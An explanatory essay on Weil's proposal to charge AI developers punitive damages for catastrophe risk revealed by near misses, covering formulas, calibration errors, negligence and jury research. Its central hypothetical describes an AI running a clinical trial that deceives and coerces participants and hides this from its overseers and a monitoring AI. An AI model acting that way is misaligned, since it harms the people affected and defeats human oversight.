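# Setting Punitive Damages for AI Catastrophe Risk Too High or Too Low

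## How a punitive award is meant to price an AI catastrophe

Punitive damages are money a court orders a defendant to pay on top of compensatory damages, which cover the harm the plaintiff suffered. Courts in the United States award them in tort cases (civil suits over wrongs other than breach of contract) to punish or to deter. In January 2024, Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, proposed a new use for them in a draft article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under his proposal, if an AI system caused a small harm in a way that suggested a catastrophe could have followed, its developer would pay for both the harm and the risk of catastrophe. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites the article under its present title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, as forthcoming in the Oregon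 Law Review in 2027.

The size of a punitive award for AI catastrophe risk depends on estimates of events that have never happened, so juries will often get it wrong. Awards that are too high may stop useful AI work or push it abroad, while awards that are too low let developers take the worst risks at almost no cost.

### Why a developer may ignore its worst risks

An AI system can injure people who neither built it nor bought it. Economists call such harm a negative externality because neither the developer's accounts nor the product's price reflects it. Liability is one remedy, since a developer that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them, up to the point where another dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of harm. A tax is another remedy, and it suits climate change, where the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly well understood but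 nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), argues that AI is the opposite case, because no one can yet measure how dangerous a given release is, but victims will often be able to identify the system that hurt them and its developer.

The remedy fails when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, gives the example of a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. The cautious release carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the more profitable one carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Expected harm to the public is $10 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second. The developer's own expected loss is under $10 billion in both, because bankruptcy limits its loss to the assets it has.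 Under strict liability, where a defendant pays for harm regardless of fault, it has no financial reason to choose the cautious release. Ramakrishnan uses the example to defend negligence, under which a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a careful developer has some chance of not having to pay.

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay an award. Even the richest AI company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster. Weil explains in the Noema magazine article *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay, further increases in that harm don't affect its finances.

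In an April 2024 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil discussed where the threshold for uncompensable harm might lie. Some harms, such as human extinction or a collapse that destroys the courts, could never lead to a lawsuit. Others would leave the courts working but exceed what any company or insurer could pay. He believed that the largest insurance policies at the time covered around $10 billion, roughly the damages for a thousand deaths at $10 million each. The draft article used a far higher threshold, $1 trillion. He suggested that courts start with a low figure and let developers prove that it should be higher. A company that could show it had a $100 billion policy would face ordinary compensatory damages up to that amount, and only the risk of harms above it would go into the punitive calculation. Insurance coverage has not obviously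 improved since then. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers as pulling back from AI altogether.

An uninsurable risk is the risk of a harm so large that no developer or insurer could pay for it. Weil described a bet on AXRP that shows how badly such a risk can distort a decision. A company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, so the expected harm is $80 billion, not counting future generations. The expected harm exceeds the expected profit, which makes the bet bad for the world, but it is still excellent for the company because the company could never pay for the harm.

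### Charging for the near miss

Because nobody can collect damages after the catastrophe, Weil proposes awarding punitive damages earlier, when there is a near miss. A near miss is a harm small enough for the developer to compensate, but caused in a way that suggests something far worse could have followed.

His standard example is an AI system that a company puts in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When the system has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part instead of reporting the problem to its human overseers. It hides this from them and from a second, more trusted AI system that monitors it. The participants fall ill and sue. The system clearly did not do what its deployers wanted, and the damage may have stayed small only because its goals were narrow or its planning short-sighted. The deployers probably could not have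 been confident beforehand that its failure would be so limited.

In Weil's example, a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Split among the hundred plaintiffs, each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The punitive multiplier, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, is 200.

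Real cases would be less tidy, with plaintiffs who suffered different injuries in different ways. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), gives a general formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages that this plaintiff receives.
- N is the total expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, $2 billion in the example.
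- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm from the same conduct. CP/CT is therefore the plaintiff's share of the ordinary damages.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to this plaintiff's injury: how far the large risk falls when the developer takes precautions against the small one. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
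- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial every plaintiff is alike, so EP/EA is 1 and S is $2 billion × 1/100, or $20 million. Suppose instead that the system's deception injured fifty of the participants, with an elasticity of 1, and a routine dosing error injured the other fifty, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is then 0.6, so each victim of deception would receive about $33.3 million and each victim of the dosing error about $6.7 million. The EP/EA term shifts money toward the injuries most closely tied to catastrophe risk, but the developer still pays $2 billion in total.

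If every injury in a case were only weakly related to the uninsurable risk, the ratio would still average 1 and the developer would owe all of N. Weil evidently does not intend this. Replying to a reader of his summary of the draft, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he wrote that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. The formula does not include that condition, so a court would have to apply it separately.

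The formula rewards the right kind of safety work. A developer that lowers N owes less in punitive damages, even if the number of small injuries stays the same. A developer that prevents some small injuries without changing N saves only on compensation. If it prevents all of them, nobody sues, and it owes no punitive damages either.

Before Weil, the economist Robin Hanson had sketched a similar idea he called "foom liability", in which punitive damages would increase by a fixed rule for each danger sign on a checklist that was present in a harmful event. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil found the rule arbitrary because it gives every item equal weight and many of the items are matters of degree, but he accepted that his own formula requires quantities that are very hard to estimate.

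### How the price can be wrong

A punitive award is meant to make developers expect to pay an amount equal to the harm they risk. The calibration factor, k, is the amount a developer expects to pay for uninsurable risk divided by the expected harm from that risk. The price is accurate when k is 1.

If k is above 1, developers are overdeterred. They take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent, or give up worthwhile activities. If k is below 1, developers are underdeterred, and take too little care or engage in too much dangerous activity. Either error can affect the care level (how thoroughly a developer tests and safeguards a system) and the activity level (whether the developer builds and releases the system, and how widely).

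Because k depends on what a developer expects before it acts, a single eccentric verdict does not make the price wrong. Weil argues that juries can be very noisy as long as they are not "systematically biased in one direction or the other". A developer facing a 50% chance of an award twice the correct amount and a 50% chance of no award still expects to pay the correct amount on average. A consistent bias in the estimates would make the expected award wrong, and it can enter at several points.

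The most obvious source of error is the probability of catastrophe. If the true probability in the clinical trial is 0.2% and juries reliably settle on 2%, the award rises to $20 billion and k is 10. If they settle on 0.02%, it falls to $200 million and k is 0.1. Weil would have specialists in testing AI models estimate the chance that the system is capable of each route to disaster, and the chance that it would take that route if capable. Adding up the expected harms gives only a lower bound on N, because the testers will not have thought of every route. The estimate must also describe the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or released the system. Weil concedes that there may be no uniquely correct figure, and would let juries choose within the range of reasonable estimates. If experts disagree by a factor of a hundred, as they easily could here, that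 range is wide enough to allow both mistaken awards above.

The draft article instructs testers not to raise their estimates in hindsight because an injury occurred, since the developer did not know that it would. Weil was a little more permissive on AXRP, where he said that the way a system failed can reveal what its makers knew or should have known, and that juries may consider this as long as they don't infer too much from it. That balance is hard for a jury to strike. His broader defense is that regulators and anyone else trying to reduce AI risk must also assume some figure, usually before a system has failed in public.

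The size of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability, and part of the difficulty in valuing it is legal. In almost every state, a suit over a death recovers nothing for the value of the victim's life to the victim. It covers the victim's medical bills and suffering before death, and the survivors' losses. Under a literal reading of these rules, a quick and painless extinction would produce no damages, because there would be no suffering and no survivors. Weil does not expect a court that had accepted the rest of his argument to go that far, but he expects the existing rules to undervalue mass death. Federal agencies, by contrast, use about $10 million per life when they weigh regulations. The cut-off for uninsurable harm also affects N, because a lower cut-off moves more of the danger into the punitive calculation.

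The elasticities are supposed to capture the link between small harms and large ones. A developer might train petty deception out of its systems but leave whatever would cause a disaster untouched, which would improve its record without making the public safer. Weil acknowledged this problem and said it was why the elasticity deserved heavy weight. There is no established method for measuring the elasticity.

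The last input is the chance that a near miss occurs at all. A developer that thinks its system will either work or fail catastrophically, with little in between, expects to pay almost nothing, whatever juries might award. It is unclear whether the formula accounts for this chance. Weil defines CT as the total *expected* compensable harm, then says that estimating it means adding up the harm the system has actually done. The two readings produce different awards whenever a near miss was less than certain. He also wants a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that increase with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. An insurer would then have to assess the risk even if the developer had dismissed it.

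### Obstacles in present law

A court following current doctrine would rarely make such an award. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which are much worse than ordinary carelessness. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law that Ramakrishnan quotes, describes this as conduct that is "outrageous" because of an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". According to Weil, most AI accidents will not meet that test, and under strict liability a plaintiff need not show any fault. Ramakrishnan is less sure that developers are safe from punitive damages. He thinks a company would invite them if it defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the danger. But the jury would be punishing the company for its attitude to the risk, and the award would not have to bear any relation to N.

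The size of the award is another obstacle, because courts have been reluctant, on constitutional due process grounds, to approve punitive damages that are a high multiple of compensatory damages. In the clinical trial, the multiple is 200. Weil points out that some precedents allow high ratios, but he knows of none that base the award on harm that did not happen. When courts have used punitive damages to correct for underpayment, the defendant had usually done a great deal of actual harm, and few victims were likely to sue successfully.

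State courts can change their own doctrine, but they could not easily make an exception for AI alone, so Weil thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation. A statute could drop the recklessness requirement before the first case arose, which might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair notice. But he told AXRP that legislatures "almost never" pass laws that make liability easier to establish.

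Weil was still presenting the framework as a proposal in a February 2026 talk advertised by Harvard College (2026). Politicians have since become more supportive of AI liability in general. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced it as a way to enforce safety. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. Easier suits would make developers pay for more of the harm they actually cause, but no court or legislature appears to have taken the further step of charging them for a catastrophe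 that did not happen.

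## Economic theory: what a wrong award does to care and to releases

### Awards when near misses are rare

A jury could estimate the danger of an AI system correctly and still set the award ten times too low. Suppose the developer in Weil's clinical trial created $2 billion of expected uninsurable harm, but the injuries that led to the lawsuit had only a 10% chance of happening. The jury awards $2 billion, the full value of the risk. But before the release, the developer had only a 10% chance of paying that sum, so its expected payment was $200 million and k was 0.1. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the $2 billion of expected harm.

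The correction follows a familiar rule in the economics of law, which Richard Craswell calls the "multiplier principle" in *Deterrence and Damages* (1999). Under this rule, the ideal penalty is the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so a violation with a 25% chance of punishment should carry a penalty of four times the harm. Polinsky and Shavell build on the same idea in *Punitive Damages* (1998), arguing that deterrence ordinarily justifies punitive damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability for the harm it caused. An AI developer is certain to escape paying for most of an uninsurable catastrophe, so Weil's proposal divides by the probability of the near miss.

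Whether his formula includes the correction depends on which of two ways CT is read. In the clinical trial, the plaintiffs together receive N × $10 million/CT. If CT is the compensable harm expected in advance, it is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, and the awards total $2 billion × 10, or $20 billion. If CT is the harm that actually occurred, it is $10 million and the awards total $2 billion.

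Weil's worked example follows the second reading, since Weil divides $2 billion among the participants without considering how likely their injuries were. But k equals 1 only under the first reading, so a statute based on the formula would need to define CT as the harm expected in advance.

The correction also removes an incentive to hide warning signs, a danger Weil has acknowledged. Under an uncorrected award, a developer can halve its expected payment by halving the chance of a near miss, even if a catastrophe remains just as likely. The correction doubles the award when that chance halves, so the expected payment stays at $2 billion.

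The uncorrected award can also overcharge a developer whose system causes several near misses. If one system caused three separate incidents and three juries each charged the full $2 billion, the developer would pay for the same risk three times. Dividing by the total harm expected across all incidents prevents this too.

The correction stops working when near misses are very rare, because the award becomes too large to collect. A developer with $100 billion in assets and insurance could pay a corrected award for a $2 billion risk if the near miss had at least a 2% chance of happening. At 1%, the corrected award would be $200 billion and the developer could pay only half, so k would be 0.5. At 0.1%, k would be 0.05. Weil concedes that liability works poorly when warning shots are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to expect that.

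In a trial over this probability, the developer would gain from arguing that the injuries had been likely all along, since that lowers the punitive award, but the same argument would suggest that it had been careless. The plaintiffs would gain from arguing that their injuries were a fluke. The correction would also raise the punitive multiplier in Weil's example from 200 to 2,000, making the constitutional objection harder to answer. Nobody could tell from the size of a $20 billion award alone whether it reflected a tenfold overestimate of the danger or was an accurate charge for a danger that seldom gives warning.

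### What a wrong price does to care

A simple calculation can show what these errors cost. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate for any real system. Let x be the developer's spending on care, in millions of dollars, and let the expected harm from a catastrophe be

2,000 × e^(−x/200).

With no care, the expected harm is $2 billion, as in Weil's example. Each additional $139 million of care halves it. Society bears the cost of the care and the harm that remains, so the best level of care minimizes

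x + 2,000 × e^(−x/200).

Total cost is lowest when another dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. That requires 10 × e^(−x/200) = 1, which gives x = 200 × ln 10, or $460.5 million. The remaining expected harm is $200 million, and the total cost is $660.5 million.

The next case assumes that the developer is strictly liable and that juries can observe how much care it took. Arlen (1998), in *Tort Damages*, gives the standard result that damages under strict liability should equal the social cost of the accident, which here means k = 1. At any other k, the developer minimizes x + k × 2,000 × e^(−x/200), so it spends 200 × ln(10k) on care, or nothing if k is 0.1 or less.

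| k | Care | Expected harm remaining | Extra cost to society | Developer's care plus expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2,000 | 1,340 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 322 | 400 | 61 | 522 |
| 1 | 461 | 200 | 0 | 661 |
| 2 | 599 | 100 | 39 | 799 |
| 10 | 921 | 20 | 280 | 1,121 |

All amounts are in millions of dollars. The extra cost to society is each row's cost to society minus the cost at k = 1. It excludes the payment, which only moves money from the developer to the plaintiffs.

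An award ten times too high makes the developer spend twice as much on care as it should, and most of the extra $460 million is wasted. An award ten times too low leads it to take no care, which costs society almost five times as much. An award that is double or half the correct amount costs society less than $70 million.

Setting awards too high and setting them too low have different effects because of how expected harm falls as spending on care rises. If each halving of the danger costs the same amount, even a very high award adds only moderate spending, while a low award leaves a great deal of harm that would have been cheap to prevent. If expected harm were instead inversely proportional to care, so that doubling care always halved the harm, a tenfold error in either direction would raise total costs by the same 74%. Nobody knows which of these relationships better describes AI.

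### When a wrong price stops a release

The developer can also decide not to release the system. Suppose releasing it would earn the developer $900 million before the costs of care and liability, and would bring other people $5 billion in benefits for which the developer is not paid.

At k = 1, care and expected payments cost the developer $660.5 million, so it releases and keeps about $240 million. Society gains $5,240 million after subtracting the cost of care and the remaining harm. The developer's costs rise with k and reach $900 million when k is about 3.3, above which it cancels the release. Just below that threshold, the developer wastes about $100 million on excessive care, but once it cancels, society loses the entire $5,240 million unless another developer supplies the same benefits.

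A tenfold overestimate therefore costs society far more than a tenfold underestimate in this case, the reverse of the result for care alone. The external benefit causes the reversal. Without it, canceling the release would cost society only $240 million, less than the $280 million wasted on care if the developer released anyway. For the same system, a tenfold overestimate costs more than a tenfold underestimate once the external benefit exceeds $1.1 billion.

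Awards that are too low can also lead developers to release systems they should withhold. Suppose a system would earn $400 million and has no external benefits. Even with the best care, it would cost society $660.5 million, so nobody should release it, and at k = 1 nobody would. At k = 0.1, the developer releases it, takes no care, and expects to pay $200 million and keep the other $200 million as profit. The public faces $2 billion in expected harm from a product worth $400 million, a net loss of $1.6 billion.

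Polinsky and Shavell's analysis suggests how k might exceed 1 in practice. Punitive damages law considers how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is, and they find both factors in tension with deterrence. If a jury adds several billion dollars because an AI company is rich or its executives were callous, that wealth or callousness will influence the company's next release decision, along with the danger of the system. They also doubt that such awards punish the right people, since the money often comes from shareholders and customers rather than the employees at fault.

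### Random error and predictable error

Weil pointed out on AXRP that juries already put figures on pain and suffering after hearing competing experts, with no precise method. He argued that such noise is tolerable if it has no consistent bias, and this holds in the illustration above for a developer that cares only about its average payment. If half of all juries award 1.9 times the correct amount and the other half award a tenth of it, the average is correct, and a developer that can't predict which kind of jury it will face spends exactly $460.5 million on care.

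Errors cancel only if the developer cannot predict them when it chooses its precautions. Suppose it knows that lawsuits over one of its systems will go to the generous juries and those over another to the stingy ones. It will take too much care with the first system and none with the second, at an average extra cost to society of about $690 million per system.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (1996) that more accurate awards can improve precautions only to the extent that injurers know, when they act, how much harm they are likely to cause. If a developer can't tell whether its system is more dangerous than others, an award based on the average danger gives it the same incentive as a precise one. But if it has tested the system and knows that it is unusually dangerous, an average award is too low. Accurate awards also give developers a reason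 to run the tests. The value of accuracy should therefore rise as pre-release testing improves.

Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, is much less confident about noisy awards in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He expects courts to estimate how small harms relate to large ones in ad hoc and highly variable ways, ignoring much of the available information. He calls the resulting signal to developers "very oblique and noisy" and suggests that they may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

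Variability alone doesn't justify this objection, but noise could make it correct in several ways. The most serious is that awards might be accurate on average but not fall when a developer takes more care, so developers wouldn't learn from them which precautions to take. If juries couldn't judge a defendant's precautions and charged every developer for $200 million of expected harm, the correct amount for a careful one, no developer would have a financial reason to be careful. Each would spend nothing on care, and the extra cost to society would be $1,340 million, the same as at k = 0.1. If juries instead charged every developer for the full $2 billion, the developer with $900 million in profit would not release at all.

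Suppose, in the same illustration, that a $100 million legal team can cut every expected award in half. At k = 1, hiring the team and reducing care saves the developer about $39 million. Spending on care falls from $461 million to $322 million, and society is about $161 million worse off, including the lawyers' fees. The team saves the developer the same amount at k = 10, so larger awards would not by themselves discourage this strategy.

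Random error can also turn into a low bias because a developer can lose only what it has. In the earlier example, a near miss has a 10% chance of happening and the accurate award is $20 billion. If half of juries award $40 billion and half award nothing, a developer with only $30 billion has an expected payment of $1.5 billion instead of $2 billion, and k falls to 0.75. Limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages have a similar effect because they reduce the highest awards without raising the lowest. Managers' fear of bankruptcy would have the opposite effect, since a volatile award would frighten them more than a fixed award of the same average size.

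Some evidence suggests that existing punitive damages are a poor signal. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998), W. Kip Viscusi compared states with and without punitive damages on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries, insurance performance and other outcomes. He found no significant deterrent effect and concluded that the awards do substantial economic harm by imposing penalties at random. The comparison is weaker evidence about companies that sell one design nationwide, because they face punitive damages in some states wherever they are based. The awards he studied also did not follow a formula based on risk. Still, his results cast doubt on the assumption that punitive damages will change behavior simply because they are large.

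Trout proposes instead to charge developers before anything goes wrong. A mandatory government program would collect a fee for each large training run, based on risk estimates from a survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Because developers would owe the fee whether or not a near miss occurs, it needs no correction for rare near misses. It still depends on an estimate of N, so if the experts are wrong by a factor of ten, the fee will be too.

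Trout criticizes the fees that nuclear plants paid for government indemnity. The fees were based on maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to be careful in other respects. He recommends basing his own fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. That fee would have the same defect unless it also fell when a developer took better precautions.

### When developers pay only if they are at fault

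All the calculations so far assume strict liability. Under negligence, the size of the award can matter much less. Robert Cooter explained why in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is what someone pays to do something permitted, and behavior changes gradually as the price changes. A sanction is a penalty for falling below a required standard. If the standard is clear, people who meet it have no reason to do more, however severe the penalty.

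If courts in the illustration set the standard at the best level of care, $460.5 million, a developer that complies spends that amount and owes nothing. It still complies, and spends no more, when k is 2, 10 or 100. It also complies when awards are too low, as long as k is above about 0.37. Below that, spending less on care and risking the award is cheaper. The developer with $900 million in profit goes ahead with its release at any k, so excessive awards no longer cost society $5,240 million.

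Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that much of this protection disappears when the standard is vague. Uncertainty encourages a developer to take too much care, because extra care lowers the chance of being found negligent, but it also encourages too little, because a careless developer may escape liability.

Either effect can be larger in the illustration, even with an accurate award. If the developer thinks the standard is equally likely to be anywhere within $100 million of the right level, it spends about $508 million. If the range is $300 million in each direction, it spends about $434 million. With a range of $200 million in each direction, the two effects happen to cancel.

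Excessive awards then push care upward. With the $200 million range and k = 10, the developer spends $660.5 million, the top of the range, to be sure of avoiding liability. The extra cost to society is about $74 million, compared with nothing under a clear standard and $280 million under strict liability. The distortion is larger if no amount of care rules out liability. If juries found even careful developers negligent half the time, k = 10 would have the same effect as strict liability at k = 5, and the developer would cancel its release.

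How clear the standard is will depend partly on the evidence courts have. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) finds that the best liability rule for AI systems that act as doctors changes with the record available to a court. Liability for the system's faults can produce the ideal incentives if the record separates the system's errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and the natural course of the disease, but if the record is too coarse, no rule may be able to. Chan also points out that developers can design the record that their future liability depends on. For a near miss, the logs showing what a system did and what its developer had tested would be just as important, and the developer would usually control them.

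Choosing the standard of care is a more basic difficulty. The right amount of care depends on the danger, so a jury that overestimates N by a factor of ten may demand $921 million of care and then apply k = 10 to any developer that falls short. Complying would cost more than the $900 million profit, so the developer would not go ahead with the release. Negligence protects against errors in N only if the standard comes from a source other than the jury, such as legislation or established industry practice.

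A negligence standard based on established practice may require too little care. Weil argues that negligence requires developers only to adopt well-established precautions, while strict liability also rewards them for finding new ones. If courts recognized only the first $200 million of precautions in the illustration, a developer would stop there. The remaining expected harm would be $736 million and the extra cost to society about $275 million, nearly the same as the waste from tenfold awards under strict liability. Cooter recommended sanctions where officials know more about what people should do than about the harm, and prices where they know more about the harm, but officials know neither very well for advanced AI.

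Scholars also disagree about whether negligence law can cover the decision to release a system. The usual view is that it regulates how carefully people act (care levels) but not how much they do (activity levels). Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call it negligent. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil applies this to AI, arguing that negligence has "no purchase" where current science can't predict or prevent a harmful behavior, because no reasonable precaution was available.

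Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a system despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which the court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He seems right that courts can decide such cases. But to decide whether a release was worth its risk, a court must estimate the risk, which reintroduces all the errors that a clear standard of care was supposed to avoid.

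### Who should pay for benefits to others

Even an accurate award could prevent a valuable release, because the developer pays for all the harm it risks but collects only part of the benefit it creates. This is Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability. He thinks it applies especially to general-purpose AI models, which are likely to produce large external benefits, as computers and the internet did. Under negligence, a jury can count those benefits in favor of finding the release reasonable, and a judge can dismiss whole categories of claims that would discourage useful activities.

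Weil accepts that AI may have external benefits but does not think they excuse developers from paying for risks. He thinks it is better to subsidize the beneficial work through grants, tax credits and prizes, on which Congress already spends billions of dollars. He calls reducing liability a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy" and would accept it only if charging developers for risk destroyed more external benefit than it prevented in harm, and if there were no more precise way to reward the benefits. Shavell also argued, in a 2018 article, that strict liability combined with subsidies is the right response in principle.

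At k = 1, strict liability does not stop the release that earns $900 million in the illustration, so society keeps the external benefits. If the developer's profit were only $500 million, the $660.5 million cost of strict liability would exceed it, the developer would cancel, and society would lose about $4,840 million. Under a clear negligence standard, the same developer would spend $460.5 million on care, owe nothing for the remaining $200 million of expected harm, and release. On these numbers Ramakrishnan is right, and without a subsidy Weil's own two conditions for easing liability are met.

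Negligence has this advantage only when the profit lies between $460.5 million and $660.5 million. It works like a $200 million grant, which Weil accurately describes as poorly targeted. Unless the jury examines the benefits of each release, a developer with no external benefits receives the same grant as one that brings the public $5 billion. With a $500 million profit and no external benefits, the release would leave society about $160 million worse off. The implicit grant is also larger for systems that are harder to make safe. If precautions were half as effective, the harm remaining after the best care would be $400 million, and negligence would leave the public to bear all of it.

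A subsidy paid on release could do better. It would also protect against mistaken awards. At k = 10, a grant of about $221 million would be enough for the $900 million release to go ahead, leaving society with $280 million of excessive care instead of a loss of $5,240 million. The government would have to pay the grant and know roughly how large the external benefits were. Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could estimate the benefits of a technology with so many unpredictable uses, or that Congress will enact such a program soon. Until it does, he argues, courts should not act as though the subsidy existed.

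His more persuasive reply concerns decisions smaller than whether to release. A well-funded developer will still remove a useful capability that adds more to its liability than to its revenue. Timing raises the same problem. Weil told AXRP that if a system carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, he would want its developer to wait, perhaps six months, for better tools to understand it. Suppose that waiting would prevent $100 million of expected harm but cost the developer $50 million in profit and other people $250 million in benefits. Under accurate strict liability the developer waits, although society gives up $300 million to avoid $100 million of harm. A grant that pays the same amount whenever the release happens doesn't change that decision. To change it, the grant would have to shrink with the delay, and every capability whose benefits go to outsiders would need a similar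 adjustment.

Many of Ramakrishnan's examples, however, have little to do with catastrophe. He describes models that answer questions about medicine doses, suggest diagnoses or send large volumes of email. Strict liability for ordinary injuries might well make developers too cautious about these uses, but such uses usually add almost no uninsurable risk, so punitive damages based on N would add almost nothing. Customers can also pay for some of the benefits.

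His example of cybersecurity is more relevant to catastrophe risk. Publishing a model that can find serious software flaws could help an attacker cripple critical infrastructure, but it could also help thousands of defenders who never pay the developer. An award based only on the attacks would discourage publication even if defenders gained more than attackers. A jury deciding whether publication was negligent could consider both the benefits to defenders and the risk of disaster, but it would have to estimate them.

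## Experiments on how juries set punitive awards

How much harm a wrong award does depends on whether it is too high or too low, so it matters which way juries tend to err. Most experiments on punitive damages concern ordinary injuries, such as those from car accidents. A jury in an AI near-miss case would have a more unusual task, because most of the award would cover a disaster that did not happen. The experiments are still useful because they show which facts change jurors' awards.

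### Agreement about blame, disagreement about dollars

In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein gave people eligible for jury service a series of personal injury cases. They judged how outrageous each defendant's conduct was, how severely a court should punish it, and how many dollars the defendant should pay. The participants largely agreed about outrage and severity, but their dollar awards varied much more. So did the awards of "synthetic juries", which the researchers made by combining individual answers.

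People can agree on how severe a punishment should be and still disagree on the dollar amount, because a dollar scale has no upper limit. Two jurors who both want severe punishment may have $1 million and $50 million in mind. *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002) describes a similar disparity between two suits against the carmaker BMW, which raised identical claims before the same judge in the same Alabama courtroom. The punitive award was $4 million in one suit and nothing in the other.

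Scatter like this does less damage than a consistent bias, as long as developers can't predict whether a jury's award will be high or low. But Kahneman and his co-authors also found that awards depended heavily on how much harm the plaintiff suffered and how large the defendant was.

Juries award less when the harm is smaller, which lowers the award in a near miss. The patients in Weil's clinical trial each suffered $100,000 of harm, and jurors who match the punishment to that injury will give little weight to the $1 trillion disaster that could have followed. Juries also award more against larger companies, so a small developer would pay less than a rich one for creating the same danger.

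Unlike real jurors, the participants in that study never discussed a case together. For *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) assembled more than 500 mock juries from over 3,000 people and compared each jury's verdict with the figures its members had chosen beforehand. The verdicts were systematically higher than the median member's figure. The researchers argue that this is because arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. They also found that discussion made dollar awards more erratic. When jurors rated severity on a scale instead, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones.

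This is good evidence that discussion pushes awards up, but it measures the change from the jurors' own starting point, not the distance from the correct award. If the median juror in the clinical trial started at $20 million and discussion doubled that to $40 million, the award would still be a fiftieth of the $2 billion that Weil's calculation requires.

### Jurors and deterrence formulas

An accurate price also requires raising the award when a near miss was unlikely, a correction that many people would dislike. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, tested whether people reason this way about wrongdoing that may go undetected. In one study, participants chose awards for personal injury cases that differed only in the probability of detection, and that probability had no effect on the awards. In another study, substantial majorities rejected policies that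 raise penalties when detection is unlikely and lower them when it is likely.

This is probably because people base punishment on what the defendant deserves, and conduct is not more wicked because it was hard to detect. In a near miss, the developer may have hidden nothing, which gives jurors even less reason to multiply the award. A jury that estimated the expected harm perfectly but did not multiply the award would leave k equal to the chance of the near miss, whether that was 10% or 1%.

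A judge could tell jurors to use a formula. To test this, Viscusi (2000), in *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, asked 353 people eligible for jury service to apply numerical instructions to a series of legal cases. Only a small minority reached the correct awards. When respondents learned how much the plaintiff's lawyer wanted, or saw media coverage of similar awards, they tended to abandon the formula and base their award on those figures instead, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Less educated respondents and members of minorities were particularly unwilling or unable to apply the formulas, so the error would depend partly on who sat on the jury.

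Anchoring would probably raise awards in an AI case. Jurors would hear experts describe a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the plaintiffs' lawyer could ask for any fraction of it. Jurors would also find it hard to apply Weil's formula, which has five inputs. The defense could offer a much lower figure, and the award might then depend on which number jurors found more believable.

### Risk analysis and hindsight

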